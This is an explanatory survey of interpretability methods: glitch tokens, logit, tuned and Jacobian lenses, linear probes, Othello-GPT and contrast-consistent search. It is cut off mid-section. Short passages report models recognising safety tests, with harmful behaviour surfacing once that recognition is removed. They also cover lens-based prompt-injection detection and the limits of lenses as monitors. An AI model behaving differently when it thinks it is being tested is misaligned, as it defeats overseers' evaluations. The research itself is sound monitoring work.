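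The method needs only prompts and outputs. Its strength is that unrelated models often share correct answers but are unlikely to share a mistake as arbitrary as reading a Reddit username as "distribute". Land and Bartolo used the same idea on models from the French company Mistral. They found that Mistral's "medium" model could not repeat strings that are typically under-trained in Meta's Llama 2. This fitted other signs, from a leaked early version, that Mistral had built the model on Llama 2. Two models could also fail on the same tokens just because they share a tokeniser and have similar training data, so giving the same wrong answers is better evidence of descent than failing on the same tokens.

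### The " petertodd" outputs

The token " petertodd", number 37444, got far more attention than most glitch tokens. It almost certainly comes from the username of Peter Todd, a Bitcoin developer. In January 2023 Watkins asked davinci-instruct-beta to repeat the string " petertodd" immediately, and the model replied "Nothing is fair in this world of madness!", spelled out with hyphens. At temperature 0 it gave two replies about equally often, this one and a long repetition of the letter N.

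Watkins then collected thousands of outputs. When he asked davinci-instruct-beta about the token " petertodd", many replies read as though he had asked about a different word, most often "tyrant", "antagonist", "entitlement" or "neoliberalism". Most of the model's poems about the token were bleak or violent, but some were kind or about cryptocurrency.

When asked for a poem about " petertodd", the more polite text-davinci-003 usually wrote about something else. In 2,000 runs, 1,042 of the poems mentioned " Leilan", a dragon goddess from Puzzle & Dragons, 488 mentioned " Pyrrha", the name of a queen in Greek myth, and 485 mentioned " Skydragon", another name from the game. Only 12 mentioned " petertodd", or 0.6 per cent (the post misprints this as 6). Shortly before OpenAI withdrew GPT-3, Watkins tested 4,608 variants of the request, combining 48 kinds of text with 96 ways of asking. " Skydragon"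 and " Leilan" were the most common substitutes, well ahead of " Pyrrha". When given a made-up name instead, the model usually wrote a dull poem about it. The substitution is therefore repeatable and does not depend on one prompt.

Watkins suggested that GPT-3 had learned at least two archetypes in Carl Jung's sense, a mixture of the Shadow and the Trickster and a Great Mother Goddess. Each archetype would correspond to a direction in the embedding space, and the tokens " petertodd" and " Leilan" would happen to lie along those directions. He called this hypothesis vague and wondered whether he was seeing patterns in noise.

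Most of what Watkins found has simpler explanations. Under-trained tokens tend to have similar vectors, so a model could easily confuse one with another. Text about Puzzle & Dragons is full of gods and dragons, which would give " Leilan" its mythical associations without any archetype. Watkins noted that online hostility towards Peter Todd may have affected " petertodd". The hundreds of dark poems about evil may also all result from the model misreading " petertodd" as "antagonist" or "tyrant", in which case their number adds little evidence for a deeper theme.

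The prompts sometimes supplied the theme as well. For his last experiment, Watkins generated more than 6,000 pages of interviews with " Leilan", using GPT-4 to ask the questions to avoid accusations that a human interviewer had led the subject. But the introduction given to GPT-3 had already described " Leilan" as an archetype associated with goddesses, compassion and the moon, so a model that only continued the text would also have produced a goddess. Watkins reported that the character lost coherence when he ran the same code on GPT-3.5 models, which split the name into different tokens. This suggests that the token had some effect, though the models also differed in other ways.

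A reader's experiment with text-davinci-003 shows how much the rest of a prompt can shape the reply without glitch tokens. The reader described a list of glitch tokens as a coded language that "something" had invented to express its state and aims, and asked the model for a sentence in that language. The reply described a powerful being that distributed its code across the universe. When the reader removed the tokens and kept the rest of the prompt, the model wrote, "I am a sentient being, striving to reach my highest potential".

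One commenter wanted Watkins to move his research to an open model such as Llama 2. The commenter pointed out that Watkins could make new glitch tokens there by feeding the model random vectors, or by adding tokens to the vocabulary and leaving them untrained. He could also use these tokens to test the archetype idea. If many random vectors also produced consistent gods and villains, such characters would be an ordinary result of unfamiliar input, and no special direction would be needed to explain " petertodd".

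### Asking GPT-J to define empty points

Watkins ran a related experiment on GPT-J. It grew out of his work with Joseph Bloom on moving the embedding of "broccoli" to change how GPT-J spelled it. He wanted to know how far he could move the embedding before GPT-J stopped treating it as a vegetable, so he put the altered vector into a prompt that asked for "a typical definition" of it and let GPT-J complete the sentence at temperature 0.

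He then tried points that belong to no token. He chose random directions from the centre of the vocabulary and moved different distances along them. "' petertodd''s last stand" summarises the results:

| Distance from the centre | Typical definitions |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | "a person who is not a member of a group" |
| About 1, where most real tokens are | Group membership, power, states of being |
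| Just beyond 1 | Religious and elite groups, exclusion, holes; animals from about 1.2 |
| About 2 to 200 | Small, round, sharp or flat things; metal, cloth, stone; plants from about 2.4 |

The regularity is striking because the points have no assigned meaning. Watkins described it as a crude, layered ontology within the embedding space and noticed that the definitions rarely mentioned modern technology. He expected GPT-3 to have something similar but could not check because OpenAI never released that model's embeddings.

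Readers proposed that layer normalisation was responsible. Before each layer of GPT-J reads a vector, it rescales the vector to a standard size, so the direction matters much more than the length. The centre of the vocabulary is about 1.7 from the origin. If a random step of length $r$ is roughly at right angles to it, the angle between the new vector and the centre is

$$\theta\approx\arctan\frac{r}{1.7}$$

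A step of 0.5 turns the vector by only 16 degrees, which fits the unchanging definition near the centre. A step of 2 turns it by 50 degrees and a step of 20 by 85, after which it can hardly turn further. The layers in Watkins's data may therefore largely reflect how much of the original direction remains. Normalisation does not explain why GPT-J's definitions described small round things in particular, and Watkins did not think anyone had explained this satisfactorily.

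The request for a definition could explain some of these themes. Words that need defining are often rare or old, and dictionaries explain them in plain terms, such as "a small hole" or "a piece of cloth". A model with no useful information about a word might fall back on the most common kind of definition. Watkins found few other prompts that worked reliably, and those gave almost the same list of themes, so the exact wording probably didn't matter. But those prompts also asked for definitions or descriptions, so that kind of request could still be the cause.

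A useful control would be to compare these results with GPT-J's definitions of invented words made of ordinary tokens. If those definitions also described small, round and sharp things, the themes would come from how GPT-J writes definitions rather than from the points in its embedding space. Later methods that have a model describe its own internal vectors need a similar control.

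## Reading the middle layers with the logit lens

The logit lens turns a vector from the middle of a model into words without a special prompt or any training, whereas Watkins had to put a vector into a prompt and ask GPT-J for a definition. nostalgebraist introduced the method in a 2020 forum post, *interpreting GPT*, and used GPT-2 because the method needs the model's weights.

### From a hidden state to a prediction

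GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, and each hidden state is a list of 1,600 numbers. To predict the next token, the model rescales the last layer's hidden state and multiplies it by an output matrix. This matrix has one row of 1,600 numbers for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. The multiplication produces one logit per token, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

Hidden states from earlier layers also have 1,600 numbers, so the same matrix fits them. The logit lens applies it to them directly:

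$$\text{logits}_l=W_U\cdot\text{LayerNorm}(h_l)$$

Here $h_l$ is the hidden state after layer $l$ at one position in the text, LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model normally performs just before its output, and $W_U$ is the output matrix. The formula gives the model's actual prediction at the last layer, and at any earlier layer it gives the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers did nothing.

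Skipping layers is possible because each one adds an update to the hidden state instead of replacing it. If $F_l$ is the update from layer $l$, then

$$h_{l+1}=h_l+F_l(h_l)$$

and the final state is $h_l$ plus all the later updates. The lens leaves those updates out.

A toy model with two layers and two numbers per hidden state shows the effect (ignoring the rescaling). Suppose the row of $W_U$ for "Rome" is (1, 0) and the row for "Paris" is (0, 1). After the first layer the hidden state is (2, 1), so the logits are 2 and 1, and the lens gives "Rome" a probability of 73 per cent. The second layer adds (0, 3), which makes the state (2, 4), and the model predicts "Paris" with a probability of 88 per cent.

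### GPT-2 reads about GPT-3

nostalgebraist's main example is the abstract of OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, which appeared after GPT-2 and so could not have been in its training data. At one point the text reads "we train GPT-3, an aut", and the next token should be "oregressive". The readings at this position and its neighbours develop roughly as follows:

1. Before the first layer, the state is the embedding of the token just read, and the lens returns more or less that token.
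2. After the first layer, the input token is no longer on top, and the probabilities are already closer to the model's final output than to the input. The top token in the earliest layers is sometimes nonsense.
3. Next come tokens that would fit the sentence but are wrong. After "aut" the lens shows "oreceptor", which would make "autoreceptor", a term from neuroscience.
4. In later layers "oregressive" takes over. In general, the logit of the top token rises steadily as the layers settle on it, and the last few layers make small adjustments.

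The readings get closer to the model's output in later layers, even when that output is wrong. For example, after "model with 175", the lens shows "million" in earlier layers and the final reading is a comma, but the next word in the paper is "billion".

In another example, the prediction changes much later in the network. The first sentence of the text contains the phrase "when people say plasma", and the second breaks off after "Other times, when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicts "plasma" as the next word. Although the repetition is obvious to a reader, "plasma" ranks low at this position until the very last layers. nostalgebraist then applied the lens at the first "plasma" and found that the word kept an unusually high rank there through the later layers. He guessed that early layers preserve rare or surprising tokens so that later positions can copy them. He also noted a problem with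 this guess, because the pieces of "GPT" in the other example were not well preserved.

### What the readings suggested

nostalgebraist concluded that GPT-2 converts its input into a rough prediction almost at once and then refines it. He offered two reasons why hidden states in the middle should make sense to a matrix meant for the end. Because each layer only adds to the state, the layers have no particular reason to change the coordinates they use. And weight decay, which penalises large weights, favours many small changes over a single large one. For example, if the penalty is the square of each change, one change of size 1 costs 1, but ten changes of 0.1 cost only 0.1 in total.

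He was surprised that the input disappeared so suddenly. He had measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities $p$ and $q$ over the vocabulary:

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the distributions $p$ and $q$ are the same. As a reader pointed out, it can change when $p$ and $q$ are swapped, so it is not a distance. When nostalgebraist compared each layer with the input instead of the output, the jump after the first layer was much smaller. Input tokens often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000, so the model had lowered their rank without discarding them.

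Other evidence supports the idea of gradual refinement. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) removed one layer at a time from EleutherAI's open model Pythia 6.9B. Removing the first layer did serious damage, but removing any other made the model's predictions almost imperceptibly worse. This would be odd if each layer depended on a precise result from the one before.

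### Where it breaks

In May 2021 nostalgebraist added a notebook that tried the lens on models of 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, including EleutherAI's GPT-Neo. It also looked separately at the two parts of each layer, the attention heads and the feed-forward network that processes each position by itself. A forum commenter, Arora, summed up its results as decent for GPT-2 at various sizes but basically useless for GPT-Neo. The notebook also had a partial repair, which keeps the model's last layer and skips only the ones in between:

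$$\text{logits}_l=W_U\cdot\text{LayerNorm}\big(h_l+F_L(h_l)\big)$$

where $F_L$ is the update from the last layer. This helped with some models, but on GPT-Neo 2.7B, Belrose and colleagues still found no interpretable predictions before layer 21.

The logit lens also worked poorly on BLOOM, an open multilingual model, and on the smallest version of Meta's OPT. In more than half of their layers, the top token was often the one the model had just read. The sudden disappearance of the input seen in GPT-2 with this lens may therefore not occur in transformers in general.

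The lens's readings can be systematically biased even when they look sensible. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probabilities over a large sample of text and compared them with the average of the model's own. For most layers of GPT-Neo 2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence. By the same measure, a small Pythia model and one 75 times larger differed by 0.0068 bits. The lens gave some tokens far too much probability regardless of the text, so a change from one layer to the next may reflect a shrinking error rather than new information.

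Another limit is that the lens converts every hidden state into a prediction of the next token. A model might represent that the sentence it is reading is false without predicting "false" as the next token. Kongmanee (2025), in *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers*, points out that a layer may contain the answer even when the lens gives a poor reading there, since a classifier trained with labels might still recover it.

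A good reading also does not prove that the model uses what the lens displays. The lens has an advantage here over a trained classifier because it uses only the model's own weights, so it cannot learn the answers from a researcher's labels, and whatever it reads stays in the running total unless a later layer cancels it. But a later layer may cancel it, and the final prediction may depend on something else. In the toy model, "Rome" is readable after the first layer but has no visible effect on the model's choice.

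### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues proposed to correct each hidden state before applying the output matrix:

$$\text{logits}_l=W_U\cdot\text{LayerNorm}(A_l h_l+b_l)$$

The vector $b_l$ adds what the skipped layers would add on average. In the toy model, if the second layer adds (0, 3) to every state, setting $b_1$ to (0, 3) makes the lens agree with the model. The matrix $A_l$ corrects for differences between the layers' coordinates, which tend to grow with depth. Together they form an affine map, which multiplies by a matrix and then adds a constant.

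The program learns a separate $A_l$ and $b_l$ for each layer while the model itself stays fixed. If $p$ is the model's final output and $q_l$ the output of the lens at layer $l$, the program minimises the average divergence between them over a large sample of text:

$$\min_{A_l,\,b_l}\ \mathbb{E}\big[D(p\,\|\,q_l)\big]$$

The lens is trained to match the model's own prediction, including its mistakes, rather than the correct next token. This reduces the risk that the lens learns facts the model never had, which was a problem with tuned cloze prompts. Training took 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and a full set of lenses for one model took under an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

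The tuned lens had much lower perplexity than the logit lens on GPT-2, GPT-Neo, GPT-NeoX-20B, Pythia, OPT and BLOOM. (Perplexity is lower when a predictor assigns higher probability to the actual next tokens.) The tuned lens also removed most of the systematic error, and on GPT-Neo 2.7B it gave plausible predictions in layers where the logit lens did not. A lens trained on Meta's LLaMA 13B worked nearly as well on Vicuna, a chat model made from it, without retraining.

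A trained map could succeed by picking up patterns that the model ignores, so Belrose and colleagues ran a causal check:

1. They searched for the direction in the hidden states whose removal changes the tuned lens's output the most. To remove a direction, they replaced each state's value along it with the average value.
2. They repeated the search for further directions, each at right angles to the ones already found.
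3. They removed each direction from the model's own hidden states, let the remaining layers run, and measured how much the real output changed.

At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, directions that had a larger effect on the lens's output also tended to have a larger effect on the model's, with a rank correlation of 0.89. The experiment found no direction that strongly affected the lens but not the model. A second experiment, on Pythia 160M, replaced part of a hidden state with the matching part from another text and compared how the lens's output and the model's output shifted. The shifts agreed better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens, and better in later layers. These results are good evidence that the lens reads directions the model uses, but they do not establish that the particular token the lens shows at a middle layer is a step in the model's reasoning.

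Halawi and colleagues (2023) used the logit lens on models prompted with mislabelled worked examples, and found that predictions from earlier layers were often more accurate than the final ones. The tuned lens also made this analysis possible on more models, and Belrose and colleagues used it to find the same pattern in BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models. On one task, accuracy peaked at around 40 to 45 per cent in an early layer and fell to chance by the last. The models had apparently worked out something about the right answer and then followed the bad examples, which a test of outputs alone would not have shown.

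Belrose and colleagues also tried to detect prompt injections, where a line of text tells the model to ignore its instructions, from how the readings changed across the layers of Pythia 12B. Detection was perfect or nearly so on five of nine tasks. But an existing method, which measures how unusual a single middle-layer hidden state is, did just as well on those five and clearly better on two of the others.

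### Lens methods in 2025 and 2026

The original logit lens is still in use, partly because it takes very little compute. *nnterp*, a software library for studying open models, includes it as a function, and Bau (2026) teaches it in the first week of a university course (*Neural Mechanics Week 1*). *Lenses* (Goswami and Bompilwar, 2024) describes an adaptation for image generators that produces pictures from the middle layers of the text encoder, which processes the prompt. Common animals such as kangaroos appear in early layers, while the dik-dik, a small antelope, takes shape gradually in later ones.

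Kongmanee used the lens to study how GPT-2 finds an answer when the prompt contains several documents. He compared the layer where the correct token first ranked highest with the layer from which it stayed highest. The gap between them was wider on average when the relevant document was in the middle of the prompt, where GPT-2 was also less accurate. This fits the idea that GPT-2 needs to refine its prediction more for such prompts, but he did not alter any layer to test it.

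The most ambitious recent work is by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July. Their Jacobian lens asks which words a hidden state tends to make the model say, either now or later in the text. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each number in one vector changes when each number in another changes slightly. For each layer $l$ they compute

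$$J_l=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{l,\,t}}\right]$$

where $t$ is the position of the hidden state and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. The average runs over positions and over a thousand texts. The lens then gives

$$\text{logits}_l=W_U\cdot\text{LayerNorm}(J_l h_l)$$

If $J_l$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this is exactly the logit lens, so Gurnee and colleagues describe their method as a refinement of the logit lens.

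The tuned lens also uses a matrix where the Jacobian lens uses $J_l$, but its matrix is trained to reproduce the model's output, while $J_l$ measures the effect of changing the hidden state. In the toy model, the second layer adds (0, 3) regardless of its input. The tuned lens learns this addition and predicts "Paris". The Jacobian of a constant addition is the identity, so the Jacobian lens still gives "Rome", as the logit lens does.

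The difference matters when a model uses an intermediate concept that it doesn't write down. On one prompt, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the answer "red" through the concept of Mars. The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successively higher layers. The logit lens also found "Mars" and "red", but gave only word fragments in the lower 58 per cent of the model. The tuned lens already ranked "red" first at 38 per cent of the model's depth, with "Mars" further down the list. Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses systematically on six kinds of prompt with known intermediate concepts.

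| Lens | What replaces the skipped layers | Predicting the model's output | Finding intermediate concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Nothing | Second for most layers | Second |
| Tuned lens | A map trained to match the output | Best | Worst |
| Jacobian lens | The average effect of a small change | Worst for most layers | Best |

They also found that in roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the tuned lens's matrix had almost no effect, and its advantage over the logit lens came from the constant $b_l$. The tuned lens therefore mostly predicted tokens that are common overall at those layers, regardless of the hidden state. This means a lens can agree better with the model's output, the main measure of success in 2023, without extracting more information from the hidden state.

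Causal evidence also supports the Jacobian lens. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, the lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. When they swapped the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions in the hidden states, the model answered "Rugby". Over many such trials in fourteen categories, the substitute was among the model's five most likely answers 88 per cent of the time. In another experiment, they told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" and then "seven" in the middle of the word "crookedly", although the model wrote neither number.

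Logit lens readings may help with models that recognise when they are being tested. In some safety evaluations, the lens showed words like "fake" and "fictional". Removing the directions associated with these words could bring out harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. The recognition could therefore be decoded, and altering it also changed what the model did.

Gurnee and colleagues call the set of concepts their lens finds a "global workspace", after a theory of consciousness in neuroscience, but take no position on whether models have experiences. The lens can identify individual concepts correctly even if this comparison fails. It still identifies only single-token concepts, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words. A list such as "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. Some readings make no sense, and well-practised computations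 may not appear in them. For these reasons, Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring with the lens would be enough to catch a misaligned model.

Outside tests of the Jacobian lens are at an early stage. Hugging Face's explainer *J-Space* repeats a small example on an open model. But *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* (2026), by a self-described beginner, reports that the Jacobian lens performed worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The post also confirms that the two lenses give identical results when the Jacobian $J_l$ is the identity.

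The post mainly measured how highly each lens ranked the token the model was about to predict, where Gurnee and colleagues also found their lens weakest. The Jacobian lens did worse on tokens further ahead too, which is more surprising, though the author fitted it on at most 150 texts. The author also warns that a lens can score well just by favouring common tokens. One altered version of the Jacobian lens beat the logit lens at seven layers, but its top token across 60 prompts was always one of nine filler tokens, such as commas and spaces. The author did not test for known intermediate concepts, and Gurnee and colleagues studied mainly large commercial models, so it is unclear whether the Jacobian lens can find such concepts in a model as small as GPT-2.

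## Linear probes and the search for a truth direction

A linear probe can look for any distinction for which a researcher has labelled examples, whereas the logit lens and its successors can only show concepts that a model is close to outputting. One such distinction is whether the sentence the model has just processed is true. Many people hoped probes would find a "truth direction", a single direction in the hidden states that separates true statements from false ones even when the model outputs falsehoods.

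### Fitting a probe

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell collected a widely used set of 6,084 statements for this purpose. The statements cover six topics, and about half are true. "Tripoli is a city in Libya" is labeled 1 for true, and "Rome is the name of a country" is labeled 0 for false. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment on a version of Meta's LLaMA with 33 billion parameters and 60 layers.

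A linear probe uses the hidden state $h$ at a statement's last word to estimate the probability that the statement is true, $p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$. It uses the last word because GPT-type models pass information only forwards, so the states at earlier words cannot reflect the whole statement. Training fits $w$ and $b$ by minimising the sum of $-\log p$ over the true statements and $-\log(1-p)$ over the false ones. The best test uses statements on a topic missing from the training data.

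Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers and fitting the probe gave $w=(2,-1)$ and $b=-0.5$. A statement with the hidden state (1.2, 0.4) gets 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.5, and $\sigma(1.5)$ is 0.82, so the probe classifies it as true. A statement with the hidden state (0.1, 0.9) gets −1.2, which gives a probability of 0.23, so the probe classifies it as false. The vector $w$ is the candidate for a truth direction, since only movement along it changes the probe's output.

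Testing a linear probe on unseen statements matters because hidden states are so long. A GPT-J hidden state has 4,096 numbers, so a linear probe can usually fit any labels, even random ones, on up to about 4,000 statements.

Azaria and Mitchell's probes were small four-layer neural networks, which can draw curved boundaries as well as straight ones. In Levinstein and Herrmann's version, probes at layer 56 correctly classified between 73 per cent (animals) and 88 per cent (cities) of the statements on an unseen topic. They scored 97 per cent on an additional set about capitals, but that set overlaps heavily with the cities set. Each figure comes from the best of ten probes, so all of them are slightly inflated.

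### Control tasks

A high score could come from the probe's own learning rather than from anything the model represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Their example was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe assigns each word one of 45 grammatical labels, such as singular noun. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. "Dog" might always be number 17 and "ran" always number 3. No language model could have learned these labels, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which word goes with which number. They defined

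$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}$$

and tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018 that predates BERT.

| Probe | Real labels (per cent) | Random labels (per cent) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

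The larger network gained 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the random one. Its score on the real task is therefore much weaker evidence that ELMo represents grammar, even though the other probe scored almost the same. Shrinking the network helped, but dropout, the usual method of keeping such probes simple, did not help consistently.

Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the input word, which helps the probe memorise.

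*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task rewards pure memorisation and does not resemble language, since "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in the task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probing method that got 74.5 per cent on random labels, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. That gap gave it the worst selectivity of the methods compared, although the paper's other tests favoured it. Selectivity is more useful as a warning about a probe's capacity to memorise than as a way to rank probes.

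### Removing the information

A selective probe still shows only that information is decodable. Ravichander and colleagues found in 2020 that models encode grammatical properties even when their task does not require them. To find out whether a model uses a property, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed it and looked at what happened to the model's predictions:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the hidden states.
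2. Delete the directions the probe relies on, by setting each hidden state's component along them to zero.
3. Train a new probe on what is left and delete its directions too. Repeat until a probe does no more than one point better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Let the model predict words from the altered states, and compare its accuracy with the original.
5. As a control, delete the same number of random directions.

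They applied this to the last layer of the smaller BERT. Before any deletion, the model identified the right word about 94 per cent of the time.

| Property | Probe accuracy (per cent) | Directions deleted | Word accuracy afterwards (per cent) | With random directions deleted (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to other words | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
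| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could find the start of a phrase with 85 per cent accuracy, but deleting this information did no harm. Deleting the coarse parts of speech did the clearest harm, lowering performance by 32 points, compared with only about 4 for deleting random directions. The result in the first row is less convincing because BERT's hidden states have 768 dimensions, so deleting 738 directions removes nearly everything, whichever directions they are.

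Elazar and colleagues conclude that a probe's accuracy does not predict how much the model relies on a property. They found almost no correlation between the two, but with only six properties they were unlikely to detect one. BERT's input in these runs also included the word it had to predict, and repeating a word from the input should not require information about where phrases begin. When they hid the word, as in BERT's training, deleting information about phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for deleting random directions. The model apparently made slight use of that information. The method also removes only what a linear probe can find, so a model could still use information stored in a more complicated form.

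### Colours, boards and maps

Other researchers used probes and related methods to look for concepts about the world. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou and colleagues (2021) asked whether models that have only read about colours arrange them roughly as people see them. They did not expect a perfect match, because how people use colour words depends on much besides perception. Later work cites the study as evidence that language models can represent simple concepts such as colour.

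With natural text, it is hard to say exactly what a model should represent. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, therefore chose Othello, a board game in which players place black and white discs and turn over any opposing discs they trap in a line. They trained a small GPT-type model, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves. Its vocabulary was 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. The training data did not include the rules or any depiction of the board.

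After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the model made an illegal top prediction only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent for an untrained copy. Li and colleagues then removed all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy on the rest. It still made illegal predictions only 0.02 per cent of the time, so it cannot simply have memorised games.

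They next trained a probe for each square to classify it as empty, black or white. The best linear probes were wrong about 20 per cent of the time, not much better than the roughly 27 per cent on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer were wrong as little as 1.7 per cent of the time on the trained model, compared with about 26 per cent on the untrained network. The trained model therefore represented the board, but seemingly not in a linear form.

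Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same model and found that linear probes work if the labels are "mine" and "theirs", from the point of view of the player about to move. The model predicts moves for both players, and the rules are the same for each, so it needs to know whose disc is on a square but not what colour it is. Simple algebra shows why the original labels hid this. Let $m$ be 1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let $t$ be 1 when it is black's turn and −1 when it is white's. Then

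$$\text{colour}=m\cdot t$$

where 1 means black and −1 means white. A linear probe can only add up weighted numbers, and no weighted sum of $m$ and $t$ equals their product. Such a probe could tell which squares were occupied but would have to guess the colours. Since about 47 per cent of squares were occupied, guessing would make it wrong on about 23.5 per cent, close to what Li and colleagues measured. The failure of a linear probe can therefore mean that the researcher chose labels that do not match the model's own distinctions.

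Li and colleagues also tested whether Othello-GPT uses its internal representation of the board. They adjusted the hidden state at the latest move until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, and repeated the adjustment at each later layer, because those layers would otherwise restore the old board from the preceding moves. The model's predictions shifted towards the moves that were legal on the altered board. This is much better evidence that the model uses the board than the probes' accuracy is, though it comes from a small model of a game in which the disc positions are nearly all there is to know. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board from them with up to 99 per cent accuracy without labelled examples. The models also learned very similar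 features.

The best-known result on real places and dates is by Gurnee and Tegmark, who reported in 2023 that Meta's Llama 2 models have structured representations of space and time. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, cites this together with Othello-GPT as a reason to think that language models have something like beliefs. That inference goes well beyond these results. A model might have learned to place Lagos near Accra on an internal map because texts often mention the two together, and being able to decode the map does not show that the model uses it to answer questions.

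### Truth and the word "not"

A truth probe that accurately classifies statements about animals, cities and inventions might be detecting a representation of truth, or of something that usually accompanies truth in short factual sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann tested this by negating statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". A probe that detects truth should give a statement and its negation opposite labels.

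| Accuracy at layer 56 (per cent) | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Original statements | 82.1 | 76.6 |
| Negations, after training on other topics without negations | 37.3 | 46.0 |
| Negations, after also training on the originals and on negations from the other topic | 56.8 | 62.9 |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score 50 per cent. On negated scientific facts the probes scored 37.3 per cent, which is below chance, as were the scores of the models that ignored "not" in the Inverse Scaling Prize. A probe completely insensitive to negation would have scored about 18 per cent, because it would have misclassified the negation of every statement it had classified correctly. The probes were therefore partly sensitive to negation, but they mostly responded to something else, perhaps whether the words of a sentence belong together.

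The last row is more damaging, because these probes were trained on every original statement with its correct label, as well as about 550 negations from the other topic, and still did only a little better than chance. Levinstein and Herrmann accept that more varied training data would probably produce better probes. But they worry that a probe trained on labels may always pick up some feature that matches truth in the training data but does not match it in other data.

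### Contrast-Consistent Search

Labels create another problem, which will get worse as models improve. If people label the training statements, a probe can learn what people believe rather than what the model represents as true, and people cannot label statements they cannot check. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (December 2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues proposed Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which needs no labels. CCS starts from the logical rule that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true.

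The method first turns each question into a pair of texts. For example, "Are cats mammals?" becomes "Are cats mammals? Yes" ($x^+$) and "Are cats mammals? No" ($x^-$). It then runs the model on both texts and saves the two hidden states.

The hidden states in each pair differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and because one text is true and the other false. To remove the first difference, the program averages the hidden states of all the "Yes" texts and subtracts that average from each of those states, then does the same for the "No" texts. Without this normalisation, a probe could satisfy the rules of logic perfectly by giving every text that ends in "Yes" a probability of 1 and every text that ends in "No" a probability of 0.

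The program then fits a linear probe, $p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$, to the normalised states. If $p^+$ and $p^-$ are its outputs for the two texts in a pair, it minimises the average over all pairs of

$$\big(p^+-(1-p^-)\big)^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could meet that condition by assigning 0.5 to every text, so the second term is small only when one of the two probabilities is near 0.

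| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | First term | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

To answer a question, the program averages $p^+$ and $1-p^-$ and checks whether the result is above 0.5. But as the first two rows of the table show, a probe that gets every answer right has the same loss as one that gets every answer wrong. When evaluating a probe, Burns and colleagues used either its answers or their opposites, whichever were more accurate on the test data. This choice uses one bit of information from the labels and means that a score can never fall below 50 per cent. They describe a way to make the choice without labels, in principle, by using statements joined with "and".

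### Why it seemed to find truth

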